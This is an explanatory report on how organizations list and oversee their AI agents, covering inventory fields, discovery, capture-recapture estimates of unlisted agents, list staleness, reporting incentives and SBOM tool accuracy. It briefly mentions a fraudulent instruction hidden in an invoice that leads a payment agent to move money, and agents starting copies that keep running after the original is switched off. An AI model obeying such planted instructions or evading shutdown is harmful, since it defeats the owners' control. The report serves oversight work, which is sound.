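# Inventories of AI Agents as a Basis for Oversight

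## What an agent inventory records and how organizations keep one

An agent inventory is a list of the AI agents that an organization runs. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little step-by-step human direction. A tool is any function or outside service that the agent can call, such as a database query, an email account or a payment interface. The list normally gives each agent's owner, purpose, model, status, tools and credentials, and what those credentials allow. Companies want such lists because a security team can't restrict or switch off an agent it doesn't know about, and anyone who investigates an agent's mistake needs to know whom to contact.

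An inventory may not be reliable, however. It may leave out agents that staff built without telling anybody, or describe an agent as it was six months ago.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer builds an agent to handle supplier bills. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent opens the mailbox, reads the attached file, looks up the supplier and purchase order in the finance system, checks that the amounts match, and instructs the bank to pay. The language model does the reading and deciding, and it acts through three tools: the mailbox, the finance system and the bank's payment interface. Each tool requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the agent is allowed access. The permissions attached to each credential determine what the agent can do with that tool.

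Permissions are easy to confuse with instructions. The company might write in the agent's prompt that it must never pay more than €5,000 without asking a person. But if the bank has set no limit on the key, a misread invoice, or a fraudulent instruction hidden inside one, could still lead the agent to move any sum in the account. An inventory entry copied from the prompt would therefore misstate what the agent is able to do, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

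No standard template for an entry has won out. IBM, in an explainer on the uncontrolled spread of agents, lists purpose, owner, data access, model version and operational status as typical fields. A fuller entry for the invoice agent, in a company that has set the payment limit at the bank, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where a checker could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Supplier invoice agent, AP-014 | The building platform's own list of agents |
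| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and pay those that agree | A sample of recent payments |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Staff directory |
| Builder | Finance systems team, using a low-code tool | Creation record on the platform |
| Model | Name, version and supplier of the language model | Configuration; the supplier's bills |
| Instructions | Prompt, version 7 | Version history |
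| Tools | Mailbox reader, finance-system connector, bank payment interface | Configuration; logs of tool calls |
| Credentials | One mailbox token, one finance-system account, one bank key, each with an expiry date | Each system's list of live credentials |
| Permissions | Read one mailbox; read supplier and order records; pay existing suppliers up to €5,000, and more with human approval | Settings in the finance system and at the bank |
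| Data | Invoices, supplier bank details | Access logs |
| Other agents it may start | One, which looks up tax numbers | Logs of past runs |
| Status | Live since March 2026; last review September 2026; next due March 2027 | Recent activity |
| Retirement | Revoke all three credentials, then delete the configuration | Each system's list of live credentials |

The right-hand column, which inventories usually omit, shows that a person could check almost every field against some outside evidence, and that this evidence is spread across half a dozen systems.

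Someone who oversees an agent uses this information to determine whether the agent exists, who answers for it, what it can reach, and whether its entry is still true. Existence is hard to establish when an agent has no entry. The trade press calls this a shadow agent, though "unlisted agent" is a better description. The entry should lead to a person with the authority to stop the agent, because a department's name is little help in an urgent situation outside working hours. If that person leaves and nobody takes over, the agent becomes orphaned, which means it still runs or holds credentials with no one responsible for it. What the agent can reach depends on its credentials, permissions and tools together. Even a perfect entry can be badly wrong three months later, so whether it is still true depends on when somebody last compared it with the systems in the right-hand column.

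### The routine for laptops and software

IT departments have long kept inventories of machines and programs, and three American documents describe much of how they do it. The most detailed is the Critical Security Controls, a list of defensive measures from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). The current edition is version 8.1, last revised in March 2025 (CIS, 2025). CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) is still based on that version. Control 1 covers devices, and Control 2 covers software.

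The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Cybersecurity Framework, version 2.0 (2024), is much looser. Its asset-management category lists two outcomes: organizations keep inventories of hardware, software, services and data, and they manage these assets throughout their life cycles. Each organization decides how and when to do this.

The third document, Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 23-01, is an order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It binds only federal civilian agencies, although CISA (2022) recommended it to everyone else. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a newer directive, BOD 26-04, telling agencies to tag all the assets they manage or expose to the internet. According to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Tenable, the newer directive replaced two earlier ones on fixing vulnerabilities, neither of which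 was 23-01.

An organization starts by writing down what it believes it has. For each device, CIS asks for the network and hardware addresses, machine name, owner, department, and whether anyone has approved it to connect. For software, the required fields are title, publisher, date of first use, and business purpose.

The next step is discovery, or looking for assets without asking their owners. CIS acknowledges that there is "rarely a single source of truth", because departments other than IT also install things. An active scanner sends messages to network addresses and records any replies, while a passive scanner monitors existing traffic. Login records and purchase orders can also help identify assets. The CIS Controls call for running active scans at least daily and reviewing passive results at least weekly, but only for mid-sized and larger organizations. The smallest organizations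 must still keep an inventory and deal with unauthorized devices.

BOD 23-01 sets longer intervals for a wider scope. Agencies must run automated discovery every seven days across all their IPv4 addresses (the older and shorter form of internet address), as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and must start a vulnerability scan of the discovered machines every 14 days. CISA's *BOD 23-01* implementation guidance explains that a scan of a large network may not finish in 14 days, in which case the agency still starts the next one on schedule and submits the results it has.

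Once the organization has two lists, it can reconcile them by comparing them and investigating each mismatch. An assessment specification from CIS describes how to compare the approved list with the list of everything detected since the last update. Items on both lists are fine, items detected but not approved count as unauthorized, and items approved but not detected need an explanation. The accuracy score is the number of items on both lists divided by the number detected.

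Suppose a company applies this measure to agents instead of devices. It has 40 agents on its approved list and detects 50, of which 35 are on the list, so it scores 35/50, or 70%. The other 15 detected agents are unauthorized, and five approved agents were not detected. But the denominator includes only detected agents, and many more may be running. If those five approved agents have been switched off and another 20 unlisted agents are running undetected, 70 agents are running in total. Coverage, the share of running agents that the inventory lists, is then 35/70, or 50%, but the score is still 70%.

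Someone then has to take responsibility for each mismatch and decide what to do about it. Under the Controls, an organization deals with unauthorized devices every week and can remove them, quarantine them or refuse them remote access. It deals with unauthorized software every month, either removing it or documenting an exception. CIS also calls for a named owner for every service account, an account used by a program rather than a person. The organization reviews the whole list at least every six months. Under the assessors' specification, an organization whose list is older than that scores zero, however accurate the list is.

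The last step is retirement, where device management practices don't suit agents well. The CIS specification allows an assessor to assume that an unauthorized device that no longer responds has left the network. That's reasonable for a laptop, but an invoice agent that has been silent for two months may still hold a working bank key, which anyone who finds it can use. IBM remarks that agents often proliferate because teams deploy them and never retire them.

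### Why agents are harder to list

An agency could fully comply with BOD 23-01 without detecting any AI agents, because the directive covers things with a network address. According to CISA, it excludes short-lived assets such as containers (packaged programs that a server starts and discards as needed) and software services that a third party manages, and it doesn't require a software inventory. Agents often run in containers or third-party services. An agent that an employee builds inside a cloud product has no address on the employer's network, so a network scan won't find it.

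AI agents are easy to create. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce let people build them with little or no code, and IBM concludes from this that nearly every department of a large enterprise can now deploy them. Buying a laptop leaves a purchase order, and new software often needs an administrator's approval, but a clerk with a license for one of these products may be able to create an agent without either.

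Agents also use human accounts. TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access* gives the example of Microsoft's finance software, Dynamics 365, where agents can create, change and delete records and invoke business logic, within the security role of the user who authenticated for them. If the invoice agent signs in as an accounts clerk, it can do what the clerk can do, and the finance system's log may record its actions as the clerk's. Someone counting service accounts to estimate the number of agents would miss this one.

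An agent can also start other agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, described how an agent might call copies of itself or program a new agent for part of a task, and warned that nobody had a method for telling when this had happened. They worried that switching off the original agent might leave the others running.

Finally, an agent's tools can change while it is in use. Many agents reach their tools through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. TechInformed reports that in Copilot Studio, an agent can use whatever tools a connected server publishes, and its set of tools changes when the server's operator updates or removes one. CIS lists unsafe capabilities introduced by silent server updates among the risks that organizations already face. The "Tools" line in the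 invoice agent's entry can therefore become false even if nobody at the company has changed anything.

People who adapt the old controls to agents have mostly responded by adding more kinds of items to the inventory. *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, published by Astrix Security, a vendor that helped write the new CIS guides, recommends starting with Controls 1 and 2 and inventorying models, agents, MCP clients and servers, and the credentials that connect them. That seems right, but it replaces one list with several that must be kept consistent. Agent bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of an agent's components, are an attempt to manage this problem.

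### What counts as one agent

Suppose the manufacturer has two subsidiaries. Both use the invoice agent with the same prompt, model and tools, so there is one configuration. Each subsidiary gives the agent its own account in the finance system, so there are two identities. At the end of the month, each subsidiary runs four copies at the same time to clear the backlog, so eight are running. On a quiet Sunday, none are. The company could defensibly say it has one, two, eight or zero agents, depending on whether it counts configurations, identities or running copies.

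The right unit depends on the task. Correcting a faulty prompt requires changing the configuration, while cutting off access requires acting on the identity that holds the credentials. An investigator trying to find out why a supplier received the same payment twice needs the particular running copy and its logs. Chan and colleagues separated the underlying system from the specific instance for similar reasons, since two instances of one system can have different tools and instructions. They also noted that investigators may need to join the logs of separate agents when one is in effect a continuation of another, with the same purpose and memory.

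The ambiguity affects published numbers. IBM cites a Gartner forecast that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, and in the same article cites a 2026 Salesforce report that the average organization uses 12 or more. Company size and the two-year gap must explain part of the difference, but the first figure is more than ten thousand times the second, and it's hard to believe that both sources count the same kind of thing.

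Organizations can probably compromise by giving each configuration an entry, listing its identities there, and tracking running copies in logs. Whatever unit they choose, a coverage figure is meaningful only if they count listed and running agents in the same unit. For example, a company that lists 40 configurations and detects 50 accounts doesn't yet know how many agents its inventory is missing.

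### An early argument for visibility

In their paper, Chan and colleagues argued for collecting information about AI agents before they became common, while acknowledging that agents at the time sometimes struggled with simple tasks. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they examined three ways to get it. They mainly addressed deployers, the companies that run an agent or its underlying model and serve it to users, because a deployer can by default see the agent's inputs and outputs.

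One measure was the agent identifier, a mark on an agent's output that shows an agent was involved and perhaps which one. In the invoice example, the payment request to the bank would carry a short header with the agent's name. The header could lead to what the paper calls an agent card, which describes the underlying system (its test results and past incidents, say), the specific instance (its tools, permissions and goals, and whether a person or another agent deployed it), and the people and firms behind it. The card resembles an inventory entry, but outsiders can consult it. A bank could refuse a request whose card didn't meet its security requirements.

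Real-time monitoring would catch some problems as they happened. An automated monitor might detect the agent making three hundred payments in a minute and pause it until a person confirmed the payments. Monitoring works best for clear rules and doesn't require storing the data. The third measure is activity logs, which are stored records of the agent's inputs and outputs. They let an investigator trace a payment back to the invoice and the instruction that caused it.

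The paper presented these measures as options for study and did not recommend adopting them immediately. It identified two large difficulties. First, when agents act on people's behalf, information about the agents is close to information about their users, and a government or a deployer could abuse it. Second, anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware bypasses the deployer. In that case, the paper suggested, providers of computing power could notice very large deployments, though a single invoice agent on an office server would be far too small for them to detect.

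The paper's measures let an organization check the written entries in its own inventory against what its agents do. A checker can use an identifier to match an entry to activity in another system, and logs to see whether the tools and permissions listed in the entry are the ones the agent has used recently.

### Declaring, discovering and refusing

Organizations can fill an inventory in three ways, and how much anyone should trust it depends largely on which one they choose.

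Owners can declare their agents through a form or survey, which produces a self-reported inventory. This takes little effort and records information no scanner could find, such as what an agent is for and who should answer for it. But it depends on people knowing that what they built counts as an agent and being willing to report it, and the inventory gives no sign of any agents they leave out.

Investigators can discover agents from the traces they leave in logs, networks, accounts, code or bills. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* describes a module that scans running processes, configuration files and code repositories for unregistered agents, and rates this as full coverage of the CIS requirement for a detailed asset inventory. That rating seems generous, because an agent in another supplier's cloud may leave no trace in any of these places. Discovery also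 tends to reveal little about the fields that declaration covers well. For example, a scan can find a live bank key without showing why anyone created it.

A system can also block unregistered agents. Software allowlisting, which is part of Control 2, does this for programs by letting a computer run only those on an approved list. For agents, the check might happen on the platform where people build them, at the server that offers the tools, or in an identity system that issues credentials only to registered agents. Builders then have a reason to register their agents, because unregistered ones won't work wherever the check applies.

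The gate has limits, however. An agent that signs in with a clerk's account may pass as the clerk. A gate that checks only whether an entry exists will also admit an agent whose entry is out of date, such as one that somebody registered to read invoices and later gave a bank key. IBM reports that many companies respond to the ungoverned spread of agents by blocking or restricting them, which tempts employees to use unapproved tools instead. Those agents would then run outside the gate, and the company would have to find them by asking or searching.

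## How much an incomplete inventory can tell in theory

A company that asks its staff about their agents and then searches for more has two lists, both probably incomplete. Statisticians have a method for estimating how many agents are missing from both. Its known weaknesses matter a great deal here, partly because the hardest agents to find are often the ones their owners have least reason to report.

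### Coverage and accuracy

An inventory's coverage is the share of running agents that it lists, while its accuracy is the share of those listed agents whose entries are correct.

Suppose two companies each run 100 agents. One lists 90 of them, but half of the entries give outdated permissions. The other lists only 45, all correctly. Both therefore have correct entries for 45 agents. When a strange payment turns up, an investigator at the first company will usually find an entry and somebody to call, but can't rely on the permissions listed. An investigator at the second company will often find no entry. The first company should check its entries against live settings, and the second should look for unlisted agents.

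Accuracy also depends on how many of an entry's fields must be right for the entry to count as correct. The invoice agent's entry had 13 fields. If each field is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 51% of such entries are entirely correct. Reporting accuracy field by field is more useful, since a wrong payment limit matters more than a wrong prompt version.

A company can measure its inventory's accuracy by checking 50 random entries, but it can't measure coverage this way because it has no complete list of running agents to sample from.

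### Estimating what both lists miss

Ecologists also have to estimate totals from incomplete counts. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of ways to tell how much a database is missing, gives the example of a biologist who catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of the next catch is marked, the seven were probably about 40% of all the fish, so there are about 17 in total.

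Suppose staff declare 120 agents, discovery finds 90, and 60 are on both lists. Discovery finds half of the declared agents, 60 of the 120. If it also finds half of all agents, then 90 is half of the total, and about 180 are running. The two lists together hold 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 agents, so about 30 are on neither.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the overlap, it is

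N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (120 × 90) / 60 = 180

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies more elaborate versions of the formula to deaths in Gaza, derives it briefly. If one list includes a share p₁ of a population of size N and another independently includes a share p₂, the expected overlap is N × p₁ × p₂. Replacing the shares with n₁/N and n₂/N, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists, and solving for N gives n₁ × n₂ divided by the overlap.

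The estimated coverage of the declared list is 120/180, or 67%. This equals 60/90, the share of discovered agents that staff had declared. CIS calculates its accuracy score for devices the same way, so a company that applies that score to agents is in effect estimating coverage. The estimate's reliability depends on the assumptions below.

Chapman's correction reduces the bias in small samples, and it still gives an answer when the lists don't overlap, where the simpler formula would divide by zero:

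N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (121 × 91) / 61 − 1 ≈ 179.5

Its usual variance formula gives a standard error of about 9.3 and a 95% interval from 161 to 198. Even if every assumption holds, the number of agents on neither list could plausibly be from 11 to 48.

The assumptions are demanding:

- No agents start or stop between the making of the two lists.
- Every entry refers to a running agent, and the company correctly recognizes which entries on the two lists are the same agent.
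- An agent's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other.
- All agents are equally likely to appear on a given list. It's enough for this to hold for one of the two, as it would if discovery were a random sample.

Failed matches push the estimate up. Staff may declare "the invoice bot" while a scan reports the same agent as an account called svc-ap-014. If the company fails to recognize 12 of the 60 true matches, the overlap drops to 48 and the estimate rises to 225. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI restaurant recommendations, had this problem when it compared a census of Google-listed venues with Foursquare's data. Duplicates, stale entries and missed name matches made the first estimate unusable. After corrections, about 1,789 of 3,516 Foursquare entries matched the census, which implied that the census covered roughly 51% of all venues. Agents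 will probably be harder to match than restaurants, which have street addresses.

Dead entries have the same effect. If 20 of the agents that only staff declared have stopped running, the company should use 100 instead of 120, and the estimate falls from 180 to 150.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

Once a company has cleaned up its lists, the more likely error is in the other direction. An agent on the company's official platform has a known owner and leaves clear records, so it is easy to declare and to detect. An agent that an employee built in another supplier's cloud may be hard to find through either declaration or detection. The table splits the same example into two such groups.

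| Where the agents run | Running | Declared | Discovered | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official platform | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Elsewhere | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 300 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The list totals haven't changed, so the formula still gives 180. But 300 agents are running, and the declared list covers 40% of them instead of 67%. The easy agents make up most of the overlap, which makes both lists look more thorough than they are.

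Some agents may have no chance of appearing on either list. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that companies' software inventories for laptops and other devices cover installed products but miss agents that have no installer. If the author of such an agent thinks of it as just a script, nobody will declare it either. Adding 50 agents of this kind to the example would raise the true total to 350 without changing either list.

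*On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports the same bias in public health and demography, where lists often overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied Chapman's formula to the results of two automated searches for a certain kind of betting market. Because of this bias, it used the estimate to diagnose how the searches failed rather than to count the markets.

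The estimate can also be too high. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that wrongly assuming equal chances of capture can bias the result in arbitrary ways. If a security team searches mainly in departments that declared nothing, for instance, the lists will overlap too little and inflate the estimate. But where the team searches everywhere and matches carefully, I expect dependence between the lists to be the larger source of error, which makes 180 closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

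Splitting the lists by type helps when the company knows the relevant types. The Lincoln-Petersen formula correctly gives 100 and 200 when applied to the two rows separately. However, only four of the agents running elsewhere appear on both lists, which is too few for a precise estimate. Chapman's version of the formula gives 171 for those agents, with a margin of 113 either way.

### Tests in software inspection

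Software engineers use the method to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several inspectors have read it. Each inspector's findings form a list, and the lists overlap where inspectors found the same defects.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested capture-recapture on requirements documents whose defects they already knew. One 17-page document, for a cash machine, had 29 defects. Professionals at NASA had inspected the documents, working separately. The researchers formed every possible group of two inspectors, then of three, and so on. They estimated the total number of defects from each group's findings and compared the estimates with the true number.

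The median estimates were consistently too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no model was accurate enough to use. With four or more, the best models were those that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others, and their median errors were between 5% and 16%. Allowing for differences in skill between inspectors helped less, though all the inspectors were experienced.

A company with one declared list and one scan is like a team with two inspectors. It could add other lists, such as supplier bills and sign-in records, but they would help much less if they all missed the same agents. Results also vary between studies. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a student project, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. In security, *Fishing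 for phishes* (2007) applied capture-recapture to two major sets of reports on phishing sites.

Briand and colleagues also describe an older approach, in which the programmer Harlan Mills planted fake defects and counted how many the testers found. Similarly, a security team could deploy 20 harmless agents without telling the people who run discovery. If they find 10, discovery probably catches about half of similar agents. Critics of Mills's approach argued that planted defects are easier to find than natural ones. The same would probably be true of agents, because a security team can only plant the kinds it has thought of.

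### How quickly a list goes out of date

The inventories made so far have been incomplete from the start. Even a complete one would lose coverage as old agents stop and new ones replace them.

Suppose agents start at a steady rate and last L days on average. Their lifetimes are exponential, which means that a running agent is equally likely to stop tomorrow however old it is. Every T days, the company makes a perfect list of everything running. After t days, a share e^(−t/L) of the listed agents are still running. New agents have replaced the others, so the total hasn't changed, and the list covers the same share of the agents now running. Averaging over the whole interval, from t = 0 to t = T, gives

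average coverage = (L/T) × (1 − e^(−T/L))

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived the same expression for a search engine that revisits web pages at regular intervals, and checked their analysis against data from 270 websites over more than four months. For agents, it gives these averages:

| Average life of an agent | List refreshed every six months | Every 30 days | Every 7 days | Every day |
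|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% | 96% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 90 days | 43% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| 7 days | 4% | 23% | 63% | 93% |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 3% | 14% | 63% |

The six-month column matches the longest interval that CIS allows between full reviews. That interval is tolerable for agents that last a year but close to useless for those that last a week. These figures are upper limits because they assume that each refresh finds every agent. If each refresh finds only 67% of agents, regardless of age, refreshing monthly gives average coverage of about 57% for agents that last 90 days.

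Updating an inventory at regular intervals gives better coverage than updating it equally often at random times. Under Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for random updates, average coverage is 1/(1 + T/L), where T is the average time between updates and L is the average lifetime of an agent. If agents last 90 days on average and the inventory is updated about once a month, coverage is 75% with random updates and 85% with a fixed schedule.

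The formula also works for individual fields, with L as the average time between changes. If five fields change independently, each every 150 days on average, the entry changes about every 30 days. With a monthly refresh, all five fields will be right 63% of the time.

Periodic lists don't suit agents that last an hour, because even a daily refresh would cover only about 4% of them. High average coverage can hide this problem. Suppose that at any moment a company runs 95 agents that last a year and five that last an hour. A monthly list would cover about 91% of running agents on average, but it would miss nearly all of the roughly 3,600 short-lived agents that run during the month. To keep track of these, the company has to record each agent when it starts, or list the configurations they start from.

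If an inventory lists configurations instead of running copies, L becomes the life of a configuration. If a configuration lasts 90 days, a monthly list covers 85% of configurations, even if each copy lasts only an hour. The company still needs logs for the individual copies. The approach also works poorly if agents write new configurations for themselves, since those may be as short-lived as the copies.

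### When an owner has reason to report

A declared list depends on people's choices as well as on timing. In a simple model, an owner lists an agent when listing it costs less than the penalty for omitting it multiplied by the chance of being caught.

Suppose listing an agent costs its manager €2,000, mostly because a security review delays the project. If someone discovers the agent unlisted, rework and lost access cost the manager €10,000. Discovery in the earlier example found 70% of the agents on the official platform and 10% of those elsewhere, so the expected penalty for not listing is €7,000 on the platform and €1,000 elsewhere. The manager therefore lists an agent only if it is on the platform, which would produce the kind of dependence between listing and discovery that made the estimate of 180 too low. For the manager to list an agent elsewhere, the company would have to discover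 more than 20% of such agents, raise the penalty above €20,000, or cut the cost of listing below €1,000.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyzed the same decision for people who commit harmful acts. In their model, people report if the sanction for reporting is no more than the expected sanction for staying silent. An authority that sets the two equal deters as many harmful acts as it would without self-reporting, and spends less on enforcement because it doesn't have to investigate those who come forward. In a version where acts differ in harm, the authority should check people most often when they report having done nothing. For agents, this suggests paying particular attention to departments that declare none or only harmless-sounding ones.

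Most agents are useful, however, and this affects whether a company should enforce listing more strictly or make it easier. Suppose the hidden agent is worth €1,500 to the manager, who now runs it unlisted at an expected cost of €1,000. If the company raises the chance of discovery to 30%, hiding costs €3,000 and listing still costs €2,000, both more than the agent is worth, so the manager gives it up. If the company instead cuts the cost of listing to €500, the manager keeps the agent and lists it.

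Kaplow and Shavell also considered why people often fail to report. The reward for reporting may be too small, people may underestimate the penalty or the risk, or they may know that they are unlikely to be detected. Some don't realize that the rule applies to them. A firm may not know, for example, that one of its chemicals is on a regulated list. Similarly, an employee who has built what the software calls a "workflow" could fail to realize that it counts as an agent.

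### A pollution inventory as a test

The US Toxics Release Inventory, which began in the late 1980s, is a large-scale test of self-reporting. Manufacturers above certain sizes must estimate and report every year how much of each listed chemical they release.

The Toxic Release Inventory's coverage was poor at first. In testimony for Congress's audit office, *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, Peach (1991) estimated that at least 36% of the facilities required to report for 1988 hadn't done so. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states estimated that there were 10,000 or more non-reporters, but EPA's regional offices had identified only 403 by March 1990. If a non-reporter's chance of being caught was about 4%, the penalty under the simple model would have to be more than 25 times the cost of reporting.

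Penalties may not have been the main issue, though. *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting* (Brehm and Hamilton, 1996) studied facilities in Minnesota and found that ignorance of the rules explained violations better than evasion did. The violators tended to be small facilities with small releases. Leaving out many of them may barely change a pollution total, but a small team's agent can hold a bank key with broad permissions, so a company can't assume that the agents missing from its list are unimportant.

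The facilities that did report weren't always accurate. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always come with similar drops in measured pollution. They also used Benford's law, which says that in many large collections of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, didn't fit this pattern, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants weren't estimating these emissions accurately. The test can't show whether the plants were dishonest or just guessing.

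A later test was more favorable. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) examined total releases from 7,684 facilities and found no sign of widespread error or manipulation. But it combined all chemicals, so it could have missed a problem with one of them. Benford's law also can't detect uniform underreporting, because halving every figure leaves the pattern intact, and the test doesn't cover facilities that never reported. I find the comparison with monitors more informative because it uses evidence that the reporting firms didn't supply.

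The incentive model also does not easily explain the record for lead. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* that reports became more accurate after a new EPA rule took effect in 2001, even though the chance of an audit and the expected penalties had apparently fallen. They suggest that the rule led firms to invest in better reporting, and that growing public awareness of the dangers of lead also contributed. A company might likewise get more accurate inventory entries by building tools that fill in an agent's permissions automatically, without raising the penalty for errors.

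## Tests of bills of materials for software, AI models and agents

Software developers already have tools that automatically produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of a program's components and how they depend on one another. Researchers have run these tools on thousands of projects and compared the results, so there is far more evidence about the accuracy of SBOMs than about the accuracy of lists of agents. An agent bill of materials extends the same kind of list to an agent's models, prompts, tools, tool servers, memory and permissions.

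### How developers make and use an SBOM

Suppose developers write the invoice agent in Python and use a public library called requests to contact the bank. Requests is a direct dependency, because the developers chose it. Requests needs another library, urllib3, to manage network connections. Urllib3 is a transitive dependency, which the agent needs even if its developers don't know about it.

Developers usually list only direct dependencies in a project file, often with a range of acceptable versions. A package manager, the program that downloads the libraries, then chooses an exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. Many package managers record the installed versions in a lock file (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025, *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*). An SBOM generator that has only the project file must work out the exact versions and indirect dependencies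 or leave them out.

The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP. A shortened CycloneDX file for the invoice agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "metadata": { "timestamp": "2026-09-14T08:00:00Z" },
  "components": [
    { "type": "library", "name": "requests", "version": "2.32.3",
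      "bom-ref": "pkg:pypi/requests@2.32.3",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/requests@2.32.3" },
    { "type": "library", "name": "urllib3", "version": "2.2.2",
      "bom-ref": "pkg:pypi/urllib3@2.2.2",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/urllib3@2.2.2" }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "pkg:pypi/requests@2.32.3",
      "dependsOn": ["pkg:pypi/urllib3@2.2.2"] }
  ]
}
```

The "purl", or package URL, identifies a package and where it comes from, in this case Python's public package index. The last lines record that the requests package depends on urllib3.

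Security teams mostly use SBOMs to find known flaws. A scanner looks up each component's name and version in public vulnerability databases, which record the affected versions. If somebody discovers a flaw in urllib3, a company can search its SBOMs for every program that contains it, including programs whose developers never chose it.

But a program with a match may still be safe, because it may never run the faulty code. In a case study, Zhou and colleagues found that 92.0% of scanner alerts were false, mainly for this reason. Checking which functions the programs call removed 61.9% of the false alerts. If the check removed no real alerts, 100 alerts would shrink to 43, eight of them real.

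The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set out seven minimum elements for an SBOM in 2021: supplier, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationships, author of the SBOM, and timestamp. CISA's 2025 revision would add the component's license and hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), the name of the tool that generated the SBOM, and the stage of development at which the tool ran. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) describes that revision as still a draft for public comment.

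American policy has encouraged SBOMs, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make them mandatory from December 2027. The Act covers products that companies place on the EU market, so it probably won't apply to an agent that a company builds only for its own use. None of NTIA's seven elements concerns a prompt, a tool or a permission.

### Different lists from the same code

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six SBOM generators on 3,287 GitHub projects, written mainly in C or C++, Java and Python. For each pair of generators, the researchers divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list. Agreement averaged 7.8% for C and C++, 12.8% for Java and 10.1% for Python. They repeated the experiment a year later with newer versions of the tools and found no significant improvement. A tool's old and new lists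 overlapped by only about half on average, so a company that updates its generator may get a very different SBOM for the same code.

These averages make the tools look somewhat worse than they are. One of the six, scancode, found almost no dependencies. Without the pairs that include it, the averages rise to about 10%, 16% and 13%. The measure also counts differences in scope as disagreement. If one tool lists 20 direct dependencies and another lists the same 20 plus 180 transitive ones, their agreement is 10% even though neither has made a mistake. The difference still matters to a customer who receives only the shorter list and doesn't know that it omits the transitive dependencies.

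Disagreement between tools doesn't show which one is right. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) describes an earlier comparison of four generators on 7,876 projects. That comparison couldn't measure the generators' precision because it had no correct list to check their output against. Wang, Wu and colleagues made such a list by hand for 100 Python projects, using the projects' own files and the import statements in their code.

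They found 660 packages. GitHub's generator did best. It found 58.5% of the packages, and 73.8% of its entries were correct, but it produced valid SBOMs for only 36 of the 100 projects. Cdxgen, the CycloneDX group's own generator, found 43%, and no other tool found more than 25%. Every tool gave the right license for less than a fifth of the packages it identified. The poor results were partly due to the projects, since about three-quarters of the 660 packages had no stated version.

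Prado and colleagues gave the generators much better input by creating fresh lock files for 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They measured what share of the packages in those files each generator listed, and also ran the generators without the lock files.

| Generator | JavaScript, with lock files | Rust, with lock files | Without lock files |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | Nearly complete for JavaScript if it can install the project; 3.2% for Rust |
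| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | Empty SBOM |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | Empty SBOM |

Most of the JavaScript gap comes from development dependencies, packages that programmers need to build or test software but that don't run in the finished product. Syft leaves them out for one JavaScript package manager and includes them for two others. In one project it listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development ones. Trivy is designed to leave them out, but a bug makes it include some of the packages they depend on.

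Whether to include these packages depends on the purpose of the list. An attacker can reach a company through a compromised testing tool, while a customer may care only about the code that runs. Prado and colleagues found that the SPDX and CycloneDX standards don't settle which packages belong in an SBOM, so each tool's developers decide for themselves.

The empty SBOMs are more worrying because Syft and Trivy gave no warning when they produced them, so a recipient could conclude that the software has no dependencies. None of the three tools filled in the supplier, although it is one of NTIA's minimum elements. The tools also sometimes gave the same package different names, which can cause a vulnerability scanner to miss it.

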